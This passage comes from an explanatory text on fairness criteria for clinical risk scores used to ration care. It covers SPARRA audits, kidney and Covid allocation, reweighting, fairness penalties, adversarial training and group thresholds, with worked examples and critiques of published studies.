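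| Places | Who gets one | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Everyone scoring 20% or 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 650 | Everyone scoring 50%, half of those scoring 20% | 375 | 275 |
| 300 | Everyone scoring 50% | 250 | 50 |

An auditor who checked the programme when it had 1,000 places would find perfect parity. After a budget cut to 300 places, group A would get five times as many places as group C. The Jensen-Shannon disparity between the groups' scores is 0.073 bits at both capacities, so an auditor who measured it would have seen a warning sign before the cut. A plot of each group's selection rate at every possible cut-off would also have shown which group would lose out, and at what capacity.

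### SPARRA, audited at every cut-off

The SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the Scottish population. General practitioners have limited time for preventive care and use the score to choose which patients receive it. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) used the records of 4.3 million people to audit the version in use since 2012.

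For each group, they plotted the share of people scoring below each cut-off. The vertical distance between two groups' curves at a cut-off is the gap in their selection rates, so if the curves coincide, demographic parity holds at any capacity. The curves were similar for men and women, for urban and rural residents, and for mainland and island residents. But people aged 65 and over scored much higher than people under 25, and people in the most deprived fifth of areas scored higher than those in the least deprived fifth, despite being nearly four years younger on average.

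The score was well calibrated in these groups, so the higher scores reflected more admissions. Enforcing demographic parity would move preventive care from older to younger people and from deprived to affluent areas.

To find out where the gaps came from, Thoma and colleagues recalculated the curves as if the two groups had the same hospital and prescription histories. The gap between white and non-white people almost disappeared, so it came mostly from differences in those histories. This doesn't settle whether the gap was fair, because people can have a short medical history if they are healthy or if they struggle to see a doctor. The records also classed 21.8% of people as non-white, several times the share in Scotland's census, so the ethnic comparison may be unreliable. Some of the gap by deprivation remained after this adjustment, largely because SPARRA uses deprivation as a predictor.

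The audit found that rates of false negatives and false positives varied widely between groups. It measured false negatives by the false omission rate, the share of unflagged patients who go on to have the outcome. This measure can rank groups in the opposite order from the usual false negative rate, so a reader who confused the two could worry about the wrong group. In the invented model with groups A and B, at a threshold of 50%, the false omission rate is higher in group A (10%, or 75 of 750) than in group B (7%, or 60 of 900), but the false negative rate is higher in group B (55%, against 38% in group A).

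### Conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity, which Matos and colleagues call conditional statistical parity, compares only patients with the same legitimate need, so it allows the groups' total shares of care to differ when their needs differ. In an invented example, a programme has 370 places for two groups of 1,000 patients, and severe illness is twice as common in group B as in group A.

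| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients given a place | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Mildly ill patients given a place | 40 of 800 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All patients given a place | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

Severely ill patients are more likely to get a place if they are in group A, but an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the programme favours group B. To achieve demographic parity, the programme would have to move 25 places from group B to group A, leaving even fewer for the group with more severe illness. To achieve conditional demographic parity, it would admit half of the severely ill patients in each group. That would move 20 places from group A to group B and widen the gap in total selection rates, to 14% in group A and 23% in group B.

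What the criterion requires depends on what the programme counts as need. If it counts nothing as need, the criterion is demographic parity. If it counts the recorded outcome, the criterion is equalized odds. If it counts only the risk score, a single list ranked by that score automatically satisfies the criterion.

Missed diagnoses can undermine this criterion just as they undermine equalized odds. If doctors had recorded 100 of the severely ill patients in group B as mildly ill, the programme could meet the criterion according to the records while giving these patients a 5% chance of a place.

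### Organ offers and the wrong condition

A study of kidney offers illustrates the danger of conditioning on a decision instead of a need. When a US transplant surgeon is offered a kidney for a patient, software from the United Network for Organ Sharing predicts how long the patient would wait for another good kidney and how likely the patient is to die first. In a pilot at 15 transplant programmes, surgeons accepted 19.7% of offers, up from 16.8%.

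*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* compares these predictions between groups using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. The divergence between Black patients and others was 0.13 overall and 0.23 among patients for whom the surgeon had made the same decision. The corresponding values were 0.09 and 0.30 between men and women, and far larger, at 4.10 and 3.66, between patients over and under 50.

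A surgeon's decision doesn't measure how much a patient needs a kidney. If surgeons accepted kidneys for Black patients only when those patients were sicker, accurate predictions would differ between Black and white patients who had received a transplant. The software would then fail the test because of the surgeons' bias, and a developer could make it pass by distorting the predictions. The samples were also tiny, since the figures come from ten kidneys with ten potential recipients each, and only one or two people per kidney received a transplant.

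The researchers also asked 83 members of the public to rate the software's fairness, and used the ratings to estimate how much weight people gave each criterion. For race, the weights were 0.14 for similar predictions across whole groups, 0.44 for similar predictions given the surgeon's decision, and 0.42 for sufficiency, which here means that surgeons make the same decisions at the same predictions. This suggests that people don't judge fairness mainly by whether predictions are similar across whole groups. The evidence is weak because the participants were younger and better educated than the US population and never stated these preferences directly.

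The researchers estimated that the public would consider the software completely fair by sex and race but completely unfair by age. They consider the age difference clinically justified, because age strongly predicts survival, and advise the network to explain this to the public. A team that relies on public opinion to choose its target should therefore find out whether people know why the groups differ.

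### Race in kidney equations and Covid-19 treatment

Changes to kidney function equations altered transplant priority in the United States by changing how need was measured. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. The standard 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients. A blood result that gave a white patient an estimate of 18 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex about 21, so the Black patient had to get sicker before qualifying.

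A new equation for estimating kidney function dropped race in 2021. From 2023, transplant hospitals had to backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the older equations had delayed. Coots and colleagues list the use of race and unequal decision rates as the two main fairness concerns about the kidney equation. Researchers cannot tell from either concern whether the estimates were wrong; they have to measure kidney function directly. The reform changed the estimate for everyone and credited waiting time to particular patients under a published rule, without setting a quota for Black patients.

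Covid-19 treatments raised the opposite question of whether to include race in a risk calculation. During the Omicron wave, there were far more infections than courses of treatment. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapies* (2022), federal guidelines for allocating these treatments stated no ethical goals, although expert committees had set goals for vaccines, such as maximizing benefit and reducing health inequities.

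Kent, Ladin and Duru (2022), in *Equal treatment for equal risk*, argue that leaving race out of the risk calculation does not treat Black and white people equally, because it ignores causes of severe Covid that are more common in some groups. Their argument supports accurate risk estimates, not demographic parity, because such estimates would give Black patients a larger share of treatment only to the extent that their risk was higher.

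The argument is hard to reconcile with the view of Paulus and Kent, who compared using race in rationing to using it in lending. One difference is that a lender who used race would probably make it harder for a disadvantaged group to get loans, whereas a Covid risk score that used race would give such a group more treatment. But race is a crude stand-in for causes such as crowded housing or exposure at work. Using it overstates the risk of a Black patient who faces neither and understates the risk of a white patient who faces both. US law probably also forbids giving individuals priority because of their race. Measuring the causes directly would avoid both problems if the data existed.

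Hospitals also wrote policies for rationing intensive care by ranking patients on expected survival in the short and longer term. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of adults in Covid units at two US hospitals, found no association between race or ethnicity and the priority score. The researchers found this reassuring but called for continued monitoring whenever hospitals use such a policy. Similar scores are evidence of similar access to care, but they are accurate only if the groups' chances of survival were also similar. Checking that requires comparing the scores with deaths.

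### Leaving sex out of a model

Removing a characteristic from a model doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. *The Impact of Race, Ethnicity, and Sex on Fairness* used the records of 39,090 glaucoma patients at seven academic eye centres to predict who would need incisional surgery. The gap in selection rates between the sexes was 0.134 when the model left out sensitive attributes and 0.038 when it included them. The smaller gap is evidence of greater fairness only if men and women needed surgery equally often.

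*Towards Fair Predictions* reports the opposite pattern in a model of mortality among 7,874 people aged 50 or over in Minnesota. With sex included, the model ranked the man above the woman 80% of the time when he died first, but ranked the woman above the man only 43% of the time when she died first. Without sex, the figures were 64% and 63%. The researchers then altered two blood measurements so that they revealed each patient's sex. The gap returned, at 77% and 46%, even though the model still did not use sex directly. A team therefore has to use its own data to measure the effect of leaving out a characteristic.

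### The case for equal chances given equal need

Some researchers think equalized odds is the right starting point for allocating scarce care as well as for diagnosis. *Towards Fair Predictions* bases this view on the philosopher John Rawls's principles that people should have equal chances whatever their background, and that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. When one group is sicker, equal shares do not direct care to the worst off. The paper argues that patients with similar needs should have a similar chance of receiving care.

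It measures this with the group-conditional concordance index, its version of the cross-group AUC for survival models. The researchers tested three models of ten-year stroke risk on combined data from three US studies. The standard survival model ranked patients about equally well within each group (an index of 0.72 for Black patients and 0.75 for white patients). But when it compared a Black and a white patient, it was right 83% of the time if the Black patient had the earlier stroke and 62% if the white patient did.

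As with groups A and B, an accurate model will tend to produce such a gap whenever the outcome is more common in one group. The researchers' mathematics shows that raising one group's predicted risk improves one of the cross-group figures and worsens the other. To close the gap, a developer would have to lower Black patients' scores relative to white patients'. If Black patients do have more strokes, this would take care away from the group in greater need, which is hard to reconcile with Rawls's concern for the worst off.

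*Towards Fair Predictions* also gives calibration a smaller role in allocation, on the mistaken grounds that a perfectly calibrated model could rank patients in completely the wrong order. If a score is calibrated, patients who score 40% have the outcome twice as often as patients who score 20%, so the group with the higher score is at higher risk. The weakness of calibration, as in the comparison with redlining, is that a calibrated score can be too coarse to rank anyone.

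According to the paper, when a service is open to everyone who qualifies, cross-group ranking matters less, and calibration, error rates and clinical benefit are more important.

### Social risk scores and equal false negative rates

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023) at the University of Florida also chose a target based on need. Their social risk score, described in *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk*, uses facts such as housing, education and food insecurity to predict hospitalization within a year, so that clinics can offer social support to the patients most likely to need it. They aimed for equal false negative rates because a patient wrongly rated as low-risk could miss out on help.

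The researchers studied 10,192 people with type 2 diabetes. After they adjusted the data to reduce bias, the false negative rate for Black patients was 1.07 times that for white patients, and the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The text of their preprint has "xx" in place of the ratio before the adjustment, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

*Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (2026) applies the method to 17,857 adults, 4.2% of whom were hospitalized within a year. One version of the model treated Black and white patients equally by missing nearly everyone who was hospitalized, with a false negative rate of 99.8% in both groups. The researchers describe this version as both the most accurate and the most balanced, with a ratio of exactly 1.00 between the groups.

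Another version, trained on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital stay, had false negative rates of 38% for Black patients, 39% for white patients and 54% for Hispanic patients. Its rates were less equal than the first version's, but in every group it found far more of the patients who needed help. The study recommends a threshold at which the first version finds 32% of hospitalized patients, and a clinic would need to know the ratios at that threshold. When places are limited, a team should calculate error rates at the number of places it has.

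### Setting fairness on the allocation itself

A team can also define fairness by the benefits patients receive, instead of by the model's scores or errors. Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* why fair predictions may not be enough. Suppose a model underestimates how much a disadvantaged group would benefit from care. If the developer corrects this but the programme still maximizes total benefit, most of the care may go to the advantaged group. If the programme instead equalizes predicted benefits using the uncorrected model, it may give the disadvantaged group more care than intended.

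Wang and Chen judge an allocation by a measure called alpha-fairness. If u is the benefit that each patient receives, its basic form is:

W = Σ u^(1 − α) / (1 − α), for any α other than 1

When α is 0, this is the total benefit. Larger values give more weight to whoever benefits least. Suppose one allocation gives two groups benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. With α at 0, the first scores 10 and the second 9, so the first is better. With α at 2, the first scores −1.11 and the second −0.45, so the second is better. Choosing α is therefore a moral decision about how much total benefit to give up for a more equal distribution.

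They tested several ways to train a model on the public version of the care management data, which covers 48,784 patients. In the table, regret is how far the resulting allocation falls short of the fairest possible one, as a share of the best score. The last column shows how much the size of prediction errors differed between Black patients and others.

| What the training aimed for | Regret | Difference in prediction error |
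|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions | 0.139 | 21.2 |
| A fair allocation | 0.129 | 71.0 |
| A fair allocation and similar errors in both groups | 0.129 | 27.2 |
| A fair allocation and accurate predictions | 0.129 | 27.3 |

Training only for a fair allocation produced very different prediction errors across groups. Adding a penalty for unequal errors removed most of that difference without making the allocation worse, but rewarding accurate predictions did the same, so the extra fairness penalty was unnecessary in this case. The gain over ordinary training was only 7%, and it disappeared when α was 0.5 or 1.5. It was much larger for a simple linear model, where regret fell from 0.193 to about 0.13.

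Two limitations of the test matter for rationing. Wang and Chen constructed each patient's "true" benefit from chronic conditions and avoidable costs, because nobody had measured how much the programme helped. They also let the programme give patients any amount of care, which is impossible with a hospital bed or a kidney.

### Many equally good allocations

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, point out that a programme with too few places usually has many equally good ways to fill them. Suppose ten people, six of them qualified, apply for five places. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person, and a model that always takes the highest scores picks one of these.

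They simulated a programme for patients with chronic illnesses, using the same care management data, and trained many models that were about equally accurate. Depending on how they generated the models, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of them.

The models also selected Black patients who were sicker than the white patients they selected. In the most equal allocation any model produced, selected Black patients had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as selected white patients. Jain and colleagues found that an equally useful allocation could have had a ratio of about 0.9, but they constructed it knowing which patients would turn out to be ill. A team cannot know that when it fills a programme's places, though better information might bring it closer to such an allocation.

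A partial lottery is more practical. In one version, a programme with 100 places gives 75 to the patients with the highest scores. The next 50 patients enter a draw for the other 25, with better odds for those with higher scores. In the simulations, the share of selected patients who qualified fell only slightly, for example from about 88% to 87% when there were places for a quarter of patients. The lottery gives patients near the cut-off a chance when the difference between their scores is too small to mean much. It does little for a qualified patient whom every model ranks near the bottom.

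### Matching the rule to the allocation

| Circumstances | Rule that fits |
|---|---|
| Good outside evidence shows equal need in all groups, but records of individual need are unreliable | Demographic parity |
| People agree on what counts as need, and the records measure it equally well in every group | Conditional demographic parity |
| The outcome itself gives a patient a claim to care, the records are reliable, and the health system accepts finding fewer cases overall | Equal opportunity |
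| Scores are calibrated in every group, and the aim is to reach as many patients with the outcome as possible | One ranked list |

If capacity may change, a team should check whichever of these rules it uses at each plausible number of places. Jensen-Shannon disparity can help spot a difference between score distributions, but a team should not aim for a disparity of 0 where needs differ between groups.

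A health system should alter a score when the score is wrong. If the score is accurate but the system wants to favour a group for another reason, such as past neglect, it should use an explicit rule. It could reserve places for the group, credit its members with extra waiting time or give them priority in a tie. Doctors can then keep using the score to advise patients.

Liver transplantation uses one score, MELD 3.0, both to predict candidates' risk of death without a transplant and to rank them. The score adds points for women. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ allocation scores, found no analysis of whether the predictions had been less accurate for women, so it is unclear whether the points correct a prediction or compensate women for worse access to transplants. The reviewers think sex could deserve a role in allocation even if the predictions were equally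 accurate for both sexes, and they recommend separating prediction from allocation.

An explicit rule also makes the loss easier to see. In the 700-place example, a health system could reserve 50 places for group B patients with a 5% risk, taking them from patients with a 20% risk. The programme would then find about 7.5 fewer cases, and the public could debate whether the reason for the reserve justified that loss.

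## Building the target into a model and measuring the cost

A team can build demographic parity or equalized odds into a model before training by reweighting patient records, during training by changing the objective, or after training by changing only the decision thresholds.

| Method | What the developer changes | Must staff know the patient's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How much each patient counts in training | Only if group is a predictor |
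| Penalty | The training loss, which rises when groups' scores differ | Only if group is a predictor |
| Adversary | The training loss, which rises when a second model can guess the group | Only if group is a predictor |
| Group thresholds | The score at which the clinic flags each group | Yes |

The invented groups A and B can illustrate what these methods do. Each group has 1,000 patients, every patient scores 5%, 20% or 50%, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the clinic flags patients whose risk is at least one in six (about 17%), which means it accepts up to five false positives for each case it finds. It then flags 500 patients in group A and 200 in group B, the same patients it flagged at the earlier threshold of 20%.

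### Reweighting the training data

The usual form of reweighting makes group membership independent of the recorded outcome, as *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* explains. Each patient in group a with outcome y gets this weight:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of patients who would be in that category if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. In the example, the weights give both groups a base rate of 15.5%. A flexible model that can distinguish the groups will learn the weighted risks instead of the true ones.

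| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a patient with the outcome | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Weight of a patient without it | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Score given to patients with a 5% risk | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Score given to patients with a 20% risk | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| Score given to patients with a 50% risk | 42.3% | 59.7% |

The 250 patients in group A with a 20% risk now fall below the clinic's threshold, while the 100 in group B stay above it. Group A's selection rate drops from 50% to 25%, and group B's stays at 20%. The clinic is much closer to parity, but only because it no longer flags some group A patients who are worth flagging.

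*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns that if a minority group really does have more of a disease, and doctors record its cases accurately, reweighting lowers the group's predicted risk and increases missed cases. The paper also describes the opposite situation. Models of postpartum depression have rated white women at higher risk than minority women, probably because of unequal screening and treatment. Giving more weight to recorded cases among minority women would move these scores in the right direction, but the size of the correction would depend on the faulty records, not on how many cases doctors had missed.

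Reweighting doesn't guarantee parity either, because it equalizes base rates but leaves differences in other predictors. In one comparison described in the surgical review, a reweighted model had the most balanced fairness results of those tested, but its ratio of selection rates was only 0.52.

Developers can also search for weights instead of calculating them. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best sets of weights found so far. On eleven datasets, two of them medical, the algorithm could find better compromises between fairness and predictive performance than other weighting methods, but its success depended on which fairness measure it optimized.

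### Adding a penalty for differences between groups

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a second term that grows as the groups' scores move apart:

Training loss = prediction error + λ × D

D is the distance between the groups' score distributions, measured over all patients for demographic parity or within each outcome for equalized odds. λ sets the weight of D relative to the prediction loss. When λ is 0, the model trains as usual. When λ is very high, the model can minimize the total loss by giving every patient almost the same score.

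The distance has to change smoothly as the scores change, because the training works by making many small adjustments and checking which way the loss moves. Gaps in selection rates are unsuitable in their raw form, since a patient's flag doesn't change at all until the score crosses the threshold. Jensen-Shannon disparity calculated from bins has the same defect. One alternative is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar patients' scores are within groups and between them:

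MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

With a suitable measure of similarity, a penalty on the difference between the groups' score distributions is 0 only when the distributions match. Penalizing only the difference between the groups' average scores takes less computation but can miss large differences. If everyone in one group scores 20%, and half of the other group scores 5% and half 35%, both averages are 20%, but a 30% threshold selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

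### Training against an adversary

The second neural network that Pfohl and colleagues trained alongside their cardiovascular model at Stanford is known as an adversary. They alternated between two steps:

1. Adjust the adversary to make its guesses more accurate.
2. Adjust the model to reduce its own prediction error minus the adversary's error.

The second step rewards the model for scores that confuse the adversary. For parity, a developer would withhold the true outcome from the adversary.

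A short derivation shows why this reduces a Jensen-Shannon divergence that the training never calculates. Take two groups of equal size, with shares P(s) and Q(s) of their patients at score s, and let M(s) be the average of the two. The best possible guess that a patient with score s comes from group A is:

q(s) = P(s) / [P(s) + Q(s)] = P(s) / 2M(s)

Suppose the adversary's error is its log-loss in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct group. The average loss of an ideal adversary is then:

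L = −½ Σ P(s) log₂ q(s) − ½ Σ Q(s) log₂ [1 − q(s)]

Substituting for q(s) takes a factor of 2 out of each logarithm, which adds up to 1 bit, and what remains is the Jensen-Shannon formula with its sign reversed:

L = 1 − JSD

For groups A and B, an ideal adversary would have a loss of 1 bit if the scores carried no information about group membership. The disparity of 0.073 bits lowers that loss to 0.927 bits. Subtracting the adversary's loss from the model's loss therefore amounts to adding the Jensen-Shannon disparity as a penalty with λ = 1, apart from a constant. When the groups differ in size, the penalty is the size-weighted version of the disparity. If the adversary is also given the outcome, the penalty is the disparity within each outcome, averaged over patients.

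A real adversary is never ideal, so its loss is higher than an ideal one's and it underestimates the disparity. A weak adversary may fail to tell the groups apart when a better one could. The developer should therefore calculate the distance between the groups' scores directly, on patients who were not used to train either network.

Adversarial training is harder when the groups' scores don't overlap at all. The disparity is then 1 bit however far apart the scores are, so moving them slightly closer together doesn't change an ideal adversary's loss, and the model gets no signal about which way to move them. The earth mover's distance avoids this problem because it falls steadily as the scores get closer. Clinical scores usually overlap a good deal, as in groups A and B.

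In the revised version of the Stanford study, adversarial training cut the earth mover's distance between the scores of men and women who had a cardiovascular event by about four-fifths. It also made the model worse at separating patients who would have an event from those who would not, with the AUC falling from 0.769 to 0.731 for men and from 0.768 to 0.749 for women. Making scores more alike across age groups caused a larger drop, from 0.773 to 0.694 overall. This is unsurprising because about 0.6% of patients aged 40 to 55 had an event, compared with about 4% of those aged 75 or over.

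In the analysis by race, one group consisted of patients whose race was unknown, few of whom had a recorded event. Adversarial training mainly brought this group's scores closer to those of the other five groups, but it made those five groups' scores, which had already matched, less similar to each other. Pfohl and colleagues also report a lower Brier score and interpret it as better calibration, but when so few patients have events, the Brier score barely changes with calibration.

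Adversarial training can also give different results each time it is run. To deal with this, *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* trained the model from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best mix of performance and fairness. The best of 100 versions will look better than it is unless the researchers test it again on new patients.

### Separate thresholds and the need for a lottery

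Hardt and his co-authors proposed a method that doesn't change the model's scores. For each group, the developer plots the TPR and FPR at every threshold. A clinic can reach any point on a straight line between two of these points by randomly choosing which of the two thresholds to use for each patient. To satisfy equalized odds, the developer picks the point with the least total harm among those that every group can reach.

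If the clinic accepts five false positives per case, the best shared point for groups A and B is a TPR of 62.5% and an FPR of 15.6%. Group A reaches it with a threshold of 50%, but no single threshold works for group B. A threshold of 20% would give group B a TPR of 63.6% and an FPR of 14.6%, which are both better than group A's rates and therefore violate equalized odds. To match group A's rates, the clinic has to leave unflagged about 11 of group B's 100 patients with a 20% risk and flag about 19 of its 800 patients with a 5% risk, all chosen at random.

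A clinician would find it hard to explain to one of those 11 patients why someone with a quarter of their risk had been flagged. But the scores stay calibrated, and the health system can withdraw the policy without retraining anything.

*KAISEN* (2026) first recalibrates the model for each group, then sets group thresholds that shrink the gap in error rates while keeping overall accuracy at or above 96% of its original level. In the example, this accuracy requirement would still allow a policy that flags nobody. Such a policy would satisfy equalized odds perfectly and classify 84.5% of patients correctly, compared with 74% under the original policy, because most patients don't have the outcome. A minimum TPR for each group would rule it out.

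*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compared threshold adjustment with reweighting and constrained training in patients taking medication for opioid addiction. Adjusting thresholds narrowed the racial gap in FPR for three types of model but widened it to nearly 15 percentage points for the fourth, a neural network. When gaps shrank, it was often because both TPR and FPR had got worse in every group compared.

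### What penalties cost on hospital data

The broadest test of penalties is by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, whose general formula for measuring departures from parity and equalized odds came up earlier. They used records from 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, about 8 million in an insurance database and 26,170 in intensive care in Boston. Their models predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions. They tried six penalties at ten strengths on each of 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and characteristic to equalize across (race, sex or age).

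The penalties usually reduced the disparity they targeted, but they also lowered the model's performance within groups. With few exceptions, each increase in a penalty for equalized odds or equal opportunity made the model perform worse for all groups, and calibration generally worsened too. Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects and sometimes reduced performance only slightly.

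In one exception, a parity penalty raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 when the model predicted readmission at Stanford. The test data probably included only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, so the gain could easily be due to chance. In another, a strong penalty for violating equal opportunity between the sexes was supposed to reduce the distance between them, but the distance rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

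Pfohl and his co-authors note that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and that methods which treat fairness as a fixed constraint might do better. Their summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), overstates the result by claiming that no technical solution to unfairness avoids a loss of accuracy. The study tested only one family of techniques, and using a better outcome label or adding a missing predictor can improve both fairness and accuracy.

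The 2022 experiment by Pfohl and colleagues is more useful because it measured net benefit, whereas a lower AUC doesn't necessarily harm anyone. They predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk from insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 who had never taken a statin, and assumed that a statin cuts the risk by 27.5%. They judged each model at the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They compared ordinary training with alternatives that included training a separate model for each group, penalizing unequal performance, and repeatedly giving more weight to the group the model currently served worst.

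Ordinary training on everyone's data typically gave each group its highest AUC. Some alternatives had slightly more net benefit in some groups, but only because their scores happened to be better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training in any group.

They then applied a penalty for equalized odds at increasing strengths. Weak penalties reduced net benefit little or not at all and slightly improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk. Strong penalties brought the groups' error rates closer together by moving everyone's score towards the average, so the model overestimated the risk of low-risk patients and underestimated that of high-risk patients. Strong penalties also reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group.

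Most of this loss came from using the wrong threshold, not from the weaker AUC. The clinic could recover much of it by finding the distorted score that corresponded to a true risk of 7.5% and using it as the threshold. But when the researchers did this, the error rates differed between groups about as much as under ordinary training, or more. The penalized model had come close to equalized odds largely because its threshold corresponded to the wrong level of risk.

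Because the study assumes equally accurate records and unlimited places, it is strong evidence against penalties for statin decisions and weaker evidence about rationing.

### Whether newer studies change the picture

Training for fairness is still uncommon in medicine. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, found nine studies that changed the training procedure, two of which used adversarial training. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report fairer models with almost no loss of performance, which seems to contradict the Stanford work.

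The most convincing study is *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, by Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025). They predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital, using 160,016 visits to an adult department in Boston and 22,222 to a children's hospital. They tried two methods on groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together.

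The first, multicalibration, adjusts a finished model. It sorts each group's patients by score, finds score ranges where the average score and the actual admission rate differ by more than one percentage point, corrects those scores, and repeats until no such range remains. It ignores sets of patients that make up less than 0.1% of the data. In the adult department, multicalibration cut the average calibration error across groups from 0.083 to 0.065, while correcting for race and gender separately cut it only to 0.074.

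The second method trained the model to minimize the highest false negative rate of any group while maintaining overall balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and one minus the FPR. The average false negative rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5%, and the AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original in every comparison. The only visible drop in performance was at the children's hospital, where the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that emphasizes PPV, fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Since the AUC didn't improve, some of the drop in false negatives may come from flagging more patients, so a hospital would also want to see each group's FPR.

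Lett and colleagues aimed to lower the worst false negative rate among the groups, not to achieve demographic parity or equalized odds. They rejected parity because admission rates differed so much (39% of white patients' visits to the adult department ended in admission, against 14% of Black patients'). They decided against equalizing false negative rates partly because a model can do that by getting worse for some groups. Their results fit the Stanford advice to calibrate the model well for everyone. Neither method can fix any bias in the admissions themselves, which are doctors' decisions. If doctors too often send sick Black patients home, a perfectly calibrated model will predict that they'll do so again.

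Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, measured parity in a model that predicted 30-day readmission for hospital patients with diabetes. They tested it on 20,203 hospital stays. They weighted the data to correct each racial group's share but, unlike the usual reweighting formula, their weights did not change base rates within groups. They also added indicators of missing information, so their results don't show the effect of the weights alone.

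| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in selection rates between racial groups | 0.206 | 0.124 |
| "Equalized odds ratio" (lowest TPR divided by highest) | 0.444 | 0.291 |
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Parity improved, but the ratio of true positive rates moved further from 1. The ratio's name is misleading because the calculation ignores false positive rates, so it measures only equal opportunity, not equalized odds. Its confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.22 to 0.69 before, 0.10 to 0.55 after), so the apparent worsening may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the exercise on synthetic insurance claims, the parity gap grew from 0.693 to 0.730.

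About 11% of the patients were readmitted. A model that gave every patient a risk score of 11% would have a Brier score of 0.099, and both versions had Brier scores more than twice as high, which is worse. Training gave the readmitted patients as much total weight as all the others combined, which inflates the risk scores. Both parity and the Brier score may have improved partly because the risk scores were less inflated, which put fewer patients above the threshold in every group.

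Goswami, Chatterjee and Sekh (2026), in *FairMed-XGB*, combined three penalties to reduce differences between men and women in emergency and intensive care data. Their loss adds the gap in selection rates, the Theil index (a measure of inequality borrowed from economics) and the earth mover's distance to the prediction error. An automated search chooses how much weight each gets. They report that the parity gap fell by 40% to 51% in the emergency data, but the figures in their own table work out at 17% to 60%:

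| Data | Parity gap before | Parity gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: diagnoses | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Emergency: medication records | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Emergency: triage | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Emergency: vital signs | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Intensive care: care records | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Intensive care: diagnoses | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Intensive care: treatments | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A gap of 0.99 means the model flagged nearly everyone of one sex and almost nobody of the other. Hardly any clinical outcome would justify that, so the first thing to check is whether the outcome label was mixed up with sex. Even after the correction, the gap was at least 0.80 in all the intensive care data.

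The Theil index is also an odd choice of penalty because it measures how much scores vary between patients, regardless of group, and is lowest when every patient gets the same score. Goswami and colleagues report that it fell from as much as 226,915 to below 1 and describe this as near-perfect parity. Their formula adds up a value for each patient, so a total below 1 would require almost identical scores. The remaining distances of up to 0.76 between the sexes rule that out. The earlier figures are probably totals and the later ones averages.

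The reported loss in AUC is less than 0.02, but error rates, calibration and net benefit are not reported for each sex, so readers can't tell whether either sex would get better care.

These results don't overturn the earlier findings. The study with good results on calibration and missed admissions had a different aim, and the two that aimed at parity offer no evidence that patients benefit. But the newer work does show that making a model fairer need not damage it. Correcting a group's calibration or lowering the worst group's false negative rate can leave the AUC unchanged.

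### Levelling down

Closing a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group is called levelling down, after an objection to equality as a goal in itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this objection, which is that if the only way to make two people equal is to harm the better-off one, and nobody gains, it is hard to see what has improved.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found a more extreme effect, in which adjusting thresholds for equalized odds lowered performance by a similar amount in every group. The paper attributes this to the method, which has to give every group the same true and false positive rates. Those rates must be achievable for all groups, so no group can do better than the least favourable one allows. An audit can therefore report a real improvement in fairness even though the model has become worse for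 every group.

Reweighting groups A and B has the same effect on one side only. The table compares the model before and after reweighting, at the threshold of one in six.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
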